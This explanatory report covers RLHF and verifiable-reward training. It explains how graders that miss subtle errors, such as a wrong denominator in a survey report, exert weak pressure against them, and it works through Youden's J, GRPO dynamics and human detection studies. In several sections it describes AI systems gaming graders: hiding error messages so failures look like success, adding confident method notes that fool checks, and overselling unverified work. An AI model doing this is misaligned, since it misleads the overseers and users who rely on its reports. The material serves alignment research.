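# Errors that raters miss and the weak training pressure against them

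## How raters' judgments train a model, and what the claim says

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers tune it to answer questions and carry out tasks. In much of this tuning, a person, another model or an automatic test judges the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A mistake that goes unnoticed brings little or no penalty, so subtle errors that the model could have avoided may survive training that removes the obvious ones. Some researchers suspect that rewarding polished work even makes subtle errors more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* recently made a complaint of this sort about models that oversell their work and leave problems unmentioned, mostly on tasks that are hard to check.

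For example, a company might ask a model for a report on a customer survey. A thousand customers returned the survey, 800 of them answered the question about renewing their contract, and 480 of those said yes. The report contains two mistakes. The columns of one table run together, and the text states that 48% of the customers who answered the question plan to renew. The correct figure is 60%, a majority, but the model divided 480 by 1,000 instead of by 800. Anyone who opens the report sees the broken table, but to catch the wrong denominator, a reader has to go back to the data and count the blanks, which few readers do. The wrong percentage is a low-visibility error, meaning one that people usually miss under the conditions in which they work.

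### From a judgment to a changed model

The best-known way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) explains step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach the model to answer requests instead of just continuing text. The model then writes two or more reports from the same survey, and a rater, a person paid or asked to judge a model's outputs, picks the best one. Developers collect many such choices. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, they used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

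When several raters judge the same outputs, developers have to combine their verdicts, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats as a separate step. This step matters for small mistakes. If one rater in five checks the denominator and the other four choose by how the tables look, a majority vote discards the careful rater's verdict, while passing on the four-to-one split keeps some record of it.

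People are too slow and expensive to score every output during training, so developers next fit a reward model, which predicts which output raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top, and it gives each output a single number, *r*. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two of these numbers into a probability:

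P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters pick a report with a clean table over an otherwise equal report whose table is broken nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 2.2. If they split evenly between a report with the right denominator and one with the wrong one, the best-fitting gap is zero, and the scores do not reflect whether the denominator is right.

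During reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want. If the model is trained too hard against it, scores can keep rising while the outputs get worse. Lambert calls this over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of outputs, but the raters' preferences between those pairs still don't reflect whatever the raters overlooked.

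### When a test or another model gives the score

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, without checking how the model reached it. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on inputs with known results. The score is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. In this report, "grader" means whatever assigns the training score, whether a rater, a reward model, an AI judge or a test suite.

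How easy an error is to catch depends on who or what checks the work. A test suite for the survey report might confirm only that the file opens, every section is present and the tables load. The report with the wrong denominator would then score 1. If the suite also had a test that compared the renewal rate with 60%, the wrong denominator would be the easiest mistake in the report to catch.

RLVR also changes a model only when its outputs get different scores. If a model writes sixteen reports and all sixteen get the same score, Lambert explains, the algorithm makes no change. That holds even if eleven of the sixteen have the wrong denominator. Many developers therefore drop problems that the starting model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and some keep only those it solves 20% to 80% of the time. These filters rely on the grader's scores, so a task on which every report passes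 the tests may be dropped from the training set while the model still gets the denominators wrong.

For work with no single right answer, developers increasingly use an AI judge with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In an example that Lambert reprints, the prompt is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, alongside clarity and good organisation. A judge can mostly check the rest by reading the response alone, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts and whether the language is engaging. Rubrics can do more to check accuracy. The same book's instructions for writing science rubrics include a reference answer and call for essential facts and common pitfalls.

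Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. The distinction is useful because a grader's random mistakes tend to average out over many outputs, whereas a model can learn to trigger systematic ones. But the rule understates human bias on errors that are hard to see, since raters who never open the spreadsheet will all miss the error in the denominator every time.

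### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that the word "reward" tends to blur.

Developers want true correctness, but nobody observes it directly. Researchers therefore rely on a gold label, the best available verdict, which might come from experts with no time limit or from a very thorough set of tests. The rater's verdict is one person's judgment after a few minutes with the output. The algorithm maximises the training score, which usually comes from a reward model that learned from such verdicts. The survey report is wrong by the gold label, acceptable to a hurried rater, and may well have a high training score.

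The training score can be wrong because the rater missed something or because the reward model predicted the rater's choices incorrectly. More data reduces the reward model's errors, since a larger sample gives a better picture of what raters choose, but it doesn't correct what raters miss. Agreement between raters, one of the checks on data quality that Coyne describes, doesn't reveal these omissions either, because raters who all skipped the same calculation will still agree.

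Developers may not see the gap open, because the training curves can look healthy throughout. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers track the training score during a run but do not make the expensive comparison with a gold standard at the same time.

### Careless errors and capability errors

An error can also outlast training because the model cannot do any better. A careless error is one the model could have avoided, or found afterwards, with the ability it already has. A capability error is one it could not have avoided, however training had rewarded it. The wrong denominator could be either. The model may reliably separate blanks from answers when a prompt asks for it, but have used the total number of rows in this report. Or it may lose track of missing values in any long spreadsheet.

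Teachers use "careless" in much the same way, for a pupil who understands the idea but gets the sum wrong. Edutopia's *can we stop calling them careless mistakes* warns that the label covers several different causes. When applied to a model, the word implies nothing about attitude.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, which is how the capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that a single success or failure does not prove whether a capacity is present. Prompt format, limits on the output and the way text reaches the model can all hold performance below competence. In an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the word "strawberry" reaches the model as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", and a model that then gets the letters wrong has a problem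 closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

The score does not distinguish between these. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes three cases that all scored zero. In one, the model had the ability, but the prompt did not help it keep track of options it had already rejected. The other two were not errors. In one of them, the model correctly refused a request in words that the grader's search pattern did not match, and in the other, it gave a correct diagnosis without the section headings that the grader expected.

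Repeating the request gives some evidence of whether a model has the ability. A model that uses the right denominator in fifteen reports out of twenty probably does, although it might be guessing between two columns. Researchers can also ask the model to check its own report, but the request is a hint that something is wrong, so they need to ask the same about correct reports and count the false alarms. A more direct test is to train with a grader that catches the error and see whether the error soon disappears. Even then, some errors remain hard to classify, because enough well-aimed reward can build an ability the model lacked. Lambert favours the view that post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pre-training, but he expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind the leading models.

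### Three claims and what would count against them

The worry about missed errors is really three claims, and they make different predictions.

The persistence claim is the most modest. It holds that missed errors remain because training does little to reduce them, and that the more rarely graders catch an error, the weaker the pressure against it. As training proceeds, broken tables should become rare while wrong denominators stay near their starting rate. If wrong denominators fell about as fast as broken tables even though no grader was catching them, that would count against the claim. Lambert notes that gains from RLVR carry over to questions, and to some domains, that the model never trained on, so checking habits rewarded in mathematics might spread to survey reports and cause such a fall. A flat error rate would not confirm the claim either, since capability errors would also stay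 flat.

The crowding-out claim is that subtle errors become more common because rewards for polish (fluency, confidence, formatting and the look of completeness), brevity or speed reduce checking wherever raters don't see its benefit. The reasoning comes from economics, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied it to AI with the example of a self-driving car, whose designers can easily reward a fast trip without speeding or crashes, but can't easily reward courtesy to other drivers.

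Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize the argument. A model divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the grader measures. Let *w* be how much the developers care about a quality, *r* how much the grader rewards it, and λ (between 0 and 1) how far the grader's score determines the model's behaviour. A measured quality has weight λr + (1 − λ)w in the model's effective objective, and an unmeasured one has only (1 − λ)w. Because total effort is fixed, the model shifts effort away from the unmeasured qualities. They add that this problem is worse because formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. Measuring correctness does not fully solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that when developers add together separate rewards for correctness and for good working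 habits, a model can earn each one independently, so it can collect the easier reward while its answers become less correct.

The claim depends on the assumption of a fixed budget, which is realistic where developers penalise long outputs, as many do when training reasoning models. The assumption matters less where checking also prevents errors that raters notice. For example, a model that recomputes its percentages will catch a column that adds up to 110%, so rewarding it for avoiding that visible error would also encourage the checking that finds wrong denominators. The claim therefore predicts that the rate of wrong denominators will rise above its starting level, most steeply where checking competes with something the grader can see. If the rate held steady or fell under strong rewards for polish, that would count against the claim. So would an equal rise under a grader that does catch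 wrong denominators, because it would suggest that training was causing general damage.

The selection claim is about how hard the remaining errors are to spot. Suppose two reports are faulty. One gives 48% in its text but 60% in the chart beside it, while the other gives 48% throughout and includes a confident note explaining its method. Raters catch the error in the first more often, so the second scores higher and training makes reports like it more common. This can happen without any intention to mislead. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will reward the hidden failure. They call this deceptive inflation. They use a second term, overjustification, for behaviour that gives up some real value to make a good impression,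 which is closer to crowding-out. Wen and colleagues designed their training experiment to look for errors that become more convincing in the way the selection claim describes.

Part of the selection claim is arithmetic, since removing the visible errors leaves the hidden ones. Invented figures for 100 reports, none of which has both a visible and a hidden error, show how large this effect can be. Throughout the example, raters catch 95% of broken tables.

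| | Broken tables | Wrong denominators | Wrong denominators caught | All faulty reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 10% | 67% |
| After, persistence only | 4 | 20 | 10% | 24% |
| After, with crowding-out | 4 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| After, with better-hidden errors | 4 | 20 | 5% | 20% |

The share of faulty reports that raters catch drops from 67% to 24%, even though there are no more wrong denominators than before and they are no harder to spot. The last two rows both end at 20%, but for different reasons. To tell those reasons apart, researchers need gold labels, a separate count for each type of error, and raters who get the same time before and after training. If those raters still catch one wrong denominator in ten, the selection claim is true only in its arithmetical sense.

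## What theory predicts when a grader misses an error

How strongly training pushes against an error depends on how much reward the error costs. For a grader that only passes or fails each output, that cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct survey reports and 80% of reports with a wrong denominator. A correct report earns 0.95 on average and a faulty one 0.80, so getting the denominator right is worth 0.15. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or J:

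J = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that grades by coin toss has a J of 0. When a share p of the outputs is wrong, the average reward is 0.95 − J × p. With a J of 0.15, cutting the error rate from 30% to 15% raises the average reward by only about 0.02.

J describes how a grader handles one type of error, and the same grader can have a different J for another. If it accepts only 10% of reports with a broken table, its J for broken tables is 0.85. (These rates, like the other figures in the worked examples below, are illustrative and come from no study.)

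Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales these gaps. The model writes several outputs for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 30% of reports have a broken table, the standard deviation is about 0.46 and the gap becomes 0.85 / 0.46, or about 1.85. If 30% have a wrong denominator instead, nearly every report passes, so the standard deviation is only 0.29 and the gap becomes about 0.51. The push against broken tables is then 3.6 times as strong as the push against wrong denominators, compared with 5.7 times before the division. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that J alone is the exact scaling factor only for versions of the algorithm that skip the division.

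### How fast errors should disappear

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into an equation for how the error rate changes during GRPO training:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here p is the share of a model's answers to a prompt that are wrong, η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J / σ is the rescaled gap from the example above. The last term reflects how often the algorithm has both right and wrong answers to compare. It is largest when half the answers are wrong, and about 28 times smaller when only 5% are. A capable model may make a careless error only occasionally, so the pressure against it is weak both because the grader tends to miss it and because it is rare.

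At the other extreme, if every answer is wrong, the last term is zero and nothing changes, because training has no right answer to reinforce. This is the case for many capability errors.

Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the error rate rises or falls. If J is positive, the error rate falls toward zero. If J is zero, the error rate drifts with no trend. If J is negative, meaning the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which variants that do better than average become more common.

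When J is positive, the theory predicts that a poor grader slows learning but does not change where it ends, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. On this account, even wrong denominators should eventually disappear, since their J of 0.15 is above zero.

The eventual decline can still be slow. Suppose broken tables and wrong denominators each start at a rate of 30%, on separate sets of tasks, and both rates follow the equation. When broken tables have fallen to 3%, wrong denominators are still at about 12%. Wrong denominators take more than four times as many steps as broken tables to reach 3%. This supports a weaker version of the persistence claim, in which subtle errors decline slowly instead of staying near their starting rate.

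To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped some of a test suite's verdicts, choosing the flip rates to produce graders with different values of J. After 1,410 training steps, they measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaging over five runs for each grader.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
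|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning went in the predicted direction. The model barely improved when J was zero, and it lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when J was slightly negative.

The grader most like one that misses subtle errors was a lenient one that passed every right program and 70% of the wrong ones. The model gained 1.8 percentage points under it, against 8.0 with a perfect grader. A strict grader with the same J, which failed some right programs but passed no wrong ones, produced a gain of 3.2 points. The equation gives a reason for the difference. About 87% of programs were wrong at the start, and if every problem had that error rate, σ would be about 0.44 with the lenient grader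 and 0.19 with the strict one. The same J would then produce a gap more than twice as large under the strict grader. The comparison reverses once most outputs are right, so this result may not carry over to a model that seldom errs.

The experiment provides less evidence about the eventual outcome of training, since Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended with more training. They also flipped verdicts at random, whereas raters don't overlook a denominator at random.

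### When careful work costs something

The equation leaves out any extra effort needed to produce a right answer instead of a wrong one. In practice, careful work often takes more words or time, and developers may penalise both.

Suppose a careful report runs longer and loses 0.2 in reward to a length penalty. For broken tables, the net benefit of avoiding the error is 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, so training still favours care. For wrong denominators it is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so training favours the error, even though the grader alone still prefers the right denominator. This illustrates the crowding-out claim. "Rate, not fate" can fail while J stays positive because the direction of training depends on the sign of J minus the reward lost by taking care.

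A penalty much smaller than 0.15 may be enough to outweigh the benefit of checking denominators, because a model that checks its work incurs the penalty on every report, including those it would have got right anyway. If 30% of unchecked reports have a wrong denominator, checking all of them raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 before subtracting the penalty. The same calculation for broken tables gives 0.255. If the penalty for each type of check is between those two amounts, the highest-scoring model will check its tables but not its denominators.

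### When raters compare two answers

The arithmetic is similar when raters choose between two answers. Suppose two reports are equally good except that one has the wrong denominator. A rater notices the error 20% of the time and picks the correct report, and otherwise picks at random. The correct report then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons, which is a score gap of about 0.4 in the Bradley-Terry model. If raters noticed the error 90% of the time, the correct report would win 95% of comparisons and the gap would be about 2.9.

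Now suppose the correct report also looks plainer. It might mention the 200 customers who left the question blank, while the other report gives a single figure with no caveat. If raters notice the error 20% of the time, and otherwise pick the plainer report only 35% of the time, the correct report wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 48% of comparisons. The best-fitting score for the wrong report is then slightly higher, and training will make reports like it more common. With that preference, raters would have to notice the error more than about 23% of the time for the correct report to win most comparisons. How often people notice such errors has to be measured in experiments.

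The loss at 48% depends on the correct reports also being the plain ones. If the data include enough pairs in which the correct report is also the polished one, a reward model can learn that raters value both qualities, and the trained model can be rewarded for both at once. Polish does harm when being right makes an answer look worse, as an honest caveat can, or when polishing takes effort away from checking.

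### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

So far we have assumed that the grader accepts each wrong denominator at random, with an 80% chance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's errors random when their probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. The probability of systematic errors also depends on other features of the output or the request. For example, a grader might accept wrong answers that contain a certain keyword.

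Nothing a model does changes the odds of a random error, which is why it can learn to trigger only systematic ones.

The same 80% acceptance rate could depend on whether the report includes a confident note about its method. If the grader accepts 90% of wrong reports with such a note and 60% of those without, and two thirds of the wrong reports have one, the average is still 80% and J is still 0.15. For a wrong report without a note, correcting the denominator raises the expected reward by 0.35, while adding a note raises it by 0.30 and is probably much easier. Once every wrong report has a note, correcting the denominator raises the expected reward by only 0.05.

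This is how the stronger form of the selection claim could come true. The surviving errors become harder to catch, and J falls from 0.15 to 0.05 without any change in the grader. J at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome, because it averages over the outputs the model produces at that point, and training changes that mix.

Egashira and colleagues suggest two better questions about a feature that fools a grader: how often the model already produces it, and whether outputs with it tend to be better or worse than the rest by the true standard, which they call conditional advantage. Frequency matters because training cannot reinforce a feature that never appears. Rewarding a common feature tends to stall progress if the feature goes with good work, and can undo what the model has learned if it goes with bad work, as happened in some of their training runs. The method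 note could have either effect, since models may write one mostly after careful work or mostly in place of it.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and found no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' equation that covers grader errors a model can learn to trigger under GRPO.

### When raters see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues have a theorem about one important source of systematic error in RLHF, which is that raters can't see everything the model did. Their raters make errors for this reason, not because they are careless or short of time.

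Let *s* be everything that happened while the model worked, *o* the part of it that the rater sees, and G(s) the true value of the work. The rater has to guess what lies behind *o*. Write B(s′ | o) for the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events s′. The value the rater assigns is then an average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Now let V be the average true value of a model's work and V_obs the average value that raters assign to it. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF favours the model with the highest V_obs. Two kinds of misjudgment separate V_obs from V. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which raters overrate the work, counting zero wherever they don't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for underrating. It follows that

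V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻

In the survey example, 30% of reports have a wrong denominator, so V is 0.70. The grader accepts 90.5% of all reports, so V_obs is 0.905. E⁺, the share of reports that are wrong but accepted, is 0.24, and E⁻, the share that are right but rejected, is 0.035.

The theorem compares the model that looks best to raters with the model that is truly best. It assumes that neither is also best by the other standard, and that the same events always look the same to the rater. The best-looking model must then show at least one of the two failings described earlier. It shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and V_obs are both higher than the truly best model's, and overjustification if its E⁻ and V are both lower. At least one must occur because the best-looking model has a higher V_obs and a lower V, which makes V_obs − V larger. By the equation above, that requires a higher E⁺ or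 a lower E⁻.

In one example of overjustification, an assistant installs a software package, and by default the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A suspicious user takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the user would rather not read. If the user is suspicious enough, training favours the detailed log. For survey reports, the equivalent would be an appendix of routine calculations that reassures raters and wastes the reader's time.

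Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. Lang and colleagues also ask what developers could learn if they knew exactly what raters believed and had unlimited choices from them. In some cases, but not all, the choices determine the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that makes no difference. When an assistant can hide error messages, a successful installation looks the same whether it hid them or not, so the choices determine only an average of the two values. A reward model could then rate hiding errors very highly and still fit every choice perfectly. In four small simulations, taking raters' beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three, although the theory had left one of those three unsettled.

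The theorem does not establish how large the inflation is, and it could be tiny. It describes a model trained to the highest possible V_obs, and it assumes that raters don't know how the model usually behaves. If they knew exactly how often its reports were wrong, and reasoned perfectly from that, V_obs would equal V. Real raters don't know this, but telling them a model's past error rate might make them less generous towards work they cannot check.

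### Effort moves to what is measured

The partial-view theorem does not require care to be scarce. The economic argument behind the crowding-out claim does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. For a fixed wage, the contractor will work until the work stops being enjoyable and will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail reduces that bonus, so the contractor stops paying attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

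Developers have no real equivalent of the fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output. The closest they can come is to train less or keep the model nearer to where it started.

The drop to zero also depends on assuming that every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. In a second example, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a school that can test basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The school should reward test results less if teaching basic skills makes it harder to teach thinking, and more if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other. The second case applies to a language model when a single check prevents both visible and hidden errors.

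The fixed-budget model of Wang and Huang can be used to estimate how much effort an unmeasured quality loses. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the developers, but the grader measures only one and rewards it at its true worth. If the grader's score determines half of the trained model's behaviour (λ = 0.5), the measured quality has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the unmeasured quality then gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. If λ is 0.8, it gets about 4%.

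They expect the problem to get worse as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair needs one, and each tool also needs its own, ten tools require 55 checks and twenty require 210. A developer who can run only two checks per tool would cover 36% of them with ten tools and 19% with twenty. This count probably exaggerates the difficulty, since one test of the final renewal rate would cover many of those interactions at once, but it is more worrying where no such test exists.

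Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a starker result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the system keeps improving its objective until it settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the system can trade away whatever remains of it for more of an included one.

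In their example, a platform that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but its objective covers only the first two. Optimisation helps at first, then does harm. In the version they simulate, total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the two omitted attributes fall to zero, the other two can together reach at most about 14.

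A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the omitted attributes must be able to fall very far, and gains elsewhere must be unable to offset that fall indefinitely.

A wrong denominator fits this model only loosely, because a grader with a J of 0.15 gives correctness little weight rather than none. Recomputing a percentage also takes few resources, so the results apply better to long tasks, where thorough checking takes many steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, even under pessimistic assumptions, people can gain value by regularly updating the objective as the situation changes. For graders, that would mean adding checks as errors are discovered instead of settling on all the tests before training begins.

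### How well the assumptions fit real training

"Rate, not fate" describes training that continues indefinitely, but real runs stop. According to Rad and colleagues, if a grader sometimes rejects correct outputs, the last errors decline only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. Halving the remaining errors then takes as many more steps as the run has already taken.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the difference permanent. The error rate settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and it settles higher when J is lower. In the survey example, a penalty that leaves broken tables at 3% leaves wrong denominators at about 9%, however long training continues. This supports the persistence claim more firmly than slow learning alone does.

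According to Gupta and Joshi, evidence on random errors is broadly consistent with this. Under a fixed training budget or a drift penalty, random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing progress. But results vary widely between models, so J does not fully determine the outcome even when the errors are random. When researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, one Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean verdicts. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its progress.

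The equation also treats each output as either right or wrong, but a long report can contain several errors. Suppose 40% of reports have a broken table, and the grader rejects 90% of those whether or not the denominator is correct. Correcting the denominator then helps only in the other 60% of reports, so its average value drops from 0.15 to 0.09. As broken tables become rarer during training, the value rises back towards 0.15. Subtle errors might therefore remain as common early in training and become rarer later, so a short experiment is a poor test of whether they persist.

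Checking can also be more worthwhile when one check would fix several errors in a report. In the earlier example, recalculating every figure subtracted 0.2 and added only 0.045 by fixing denominators. If one report in five also had a visible error that the same recalculation would fix, the gain would rise to about 0.21, slightly more than the 0.2 subtracted. Crowding-out is therefore most likely for errors that need a separate check.

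These calculations treat each kind of task separately, but one model learns from all of them. Suppose 20% of training tasks have a test that catches every wrong denominator, so J is 0.95 on those tasks, and the rest have the lenient grader. If the model learns a single habit of checking for all tasks, the average value of a right denominator is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31. This is about twice the value under the lenient grader alone, and it outweighs the length penalty of 0.2. If the model can distinguish the tasks with the test, it can learn to check only those, and checking on the lenient tasks again has a net value of −0.05. Which of these happens depends on how the model generalises, which none of these theories describes.

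## Controlled tests of how many known errors people catch

The cleanest way to measure how often people notice errors is to plant some in otherwise good work and count how many they catch. A full test also counts false alarms, which are correct outputs that people mark as wrong. A rater who rejects everything catches every planted error but has a J (detection rate minus false alarm rate) of 0.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

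Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote one function for each task. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They handed in each function when they were happy with it, but it first had to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

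The researchers decided in advance what the agent would write. Each person got two correct functions, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. A visible failure made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained what had gone wrong. A silent defect broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the function with a visible failure returned an empty result, while the one with a silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. These errors closely resemble the broken table and the wrong denominator in the survey report.

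Participants repaired the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. They readily spotted the visible failures, but they had to, because they could not hand in code that failed the checks. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how many visible failures people fixed, or how often people tried to fix code that was already right, so J can't be calculated from their results.

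The 39% is also an average over six very different defects. Nine of twelve people fixed the billing function, but only one of twelve fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". To expose that mistake, someone has to test a class that starts at the exact minute another ends.

Most people who missed a defect were confident in their work. After each task they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for the rest. A developer who gave more weight to confident raters would gain very little on errors like these. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they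 rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they repaired. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because some people habitually call themselves thorough.

The researchers also traced each person's checking step by step, which makes it possible to see where the 43 failures happened:

| Where checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
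| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Laziness explains few of these missed errors. In 37 of the 43 tasks, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but their extra checks usually could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Several people asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which did not show them what the tests had skipped.

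A rater only has to reject faulty work, not repair it, so the four people who saw the problem but could not fix it would count as successes. On that basis, participants noticed the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks, or 45%.

Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the repair rate. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so checking for longer would help less than the gap suggests.

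The share of participants who recognised the defect rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second, but this rise is harder to interpret. About nine in ten went beyond the automatic checks in both rounds. Participants saw their first-round results before starting the second, and one said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap. Suspicion or practice with the format could explain the rise. A rater who never learns which past judgments were wrong is in a position closer to that of participants in the first round, who repaired 28% of the defects.

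### Experts checking an AI judge's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice errors planted in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, and also measured false alarms. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, each watched twelve videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the judge's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly moved some of the scores by two points or more. They had warned the participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

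The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.34. This is higher than the 0.15 assumed earlier for wrong denominators but far below the 0.85 for broken tables.

Detection rose with the size of the error. Experts caught 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If the false-alarm rate is 10% for every error size, J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) rises from 0.19 to 0.45. Training on these experts' verdicts would then push more than twice as hard against four-point errors as against two-point errors.

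The experts had some advantages over an ordinary rater. They had already watched every video and formed their own view, and the researchers had discarded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. But scoring a video's pacing is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately in the first round. Some of the 56% may therefore reflect honest disagreement, which would not arise over a wrong percentage.

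One error in the experiment was not introduced deliberately. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of the division instead of before it starts. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it unaided, though one commented on not knowing enough biology to judge. Watching the video again would not have helped. Raters can miss an error because they do not look for it or because they would not recognise it, and more effort helps only with the first problem.

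### Following an AI's wrong answer

People can also accept errors they are capable of catching. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with 1,372 people and puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone can confirm by adding up the prices that it costs 5 cents.

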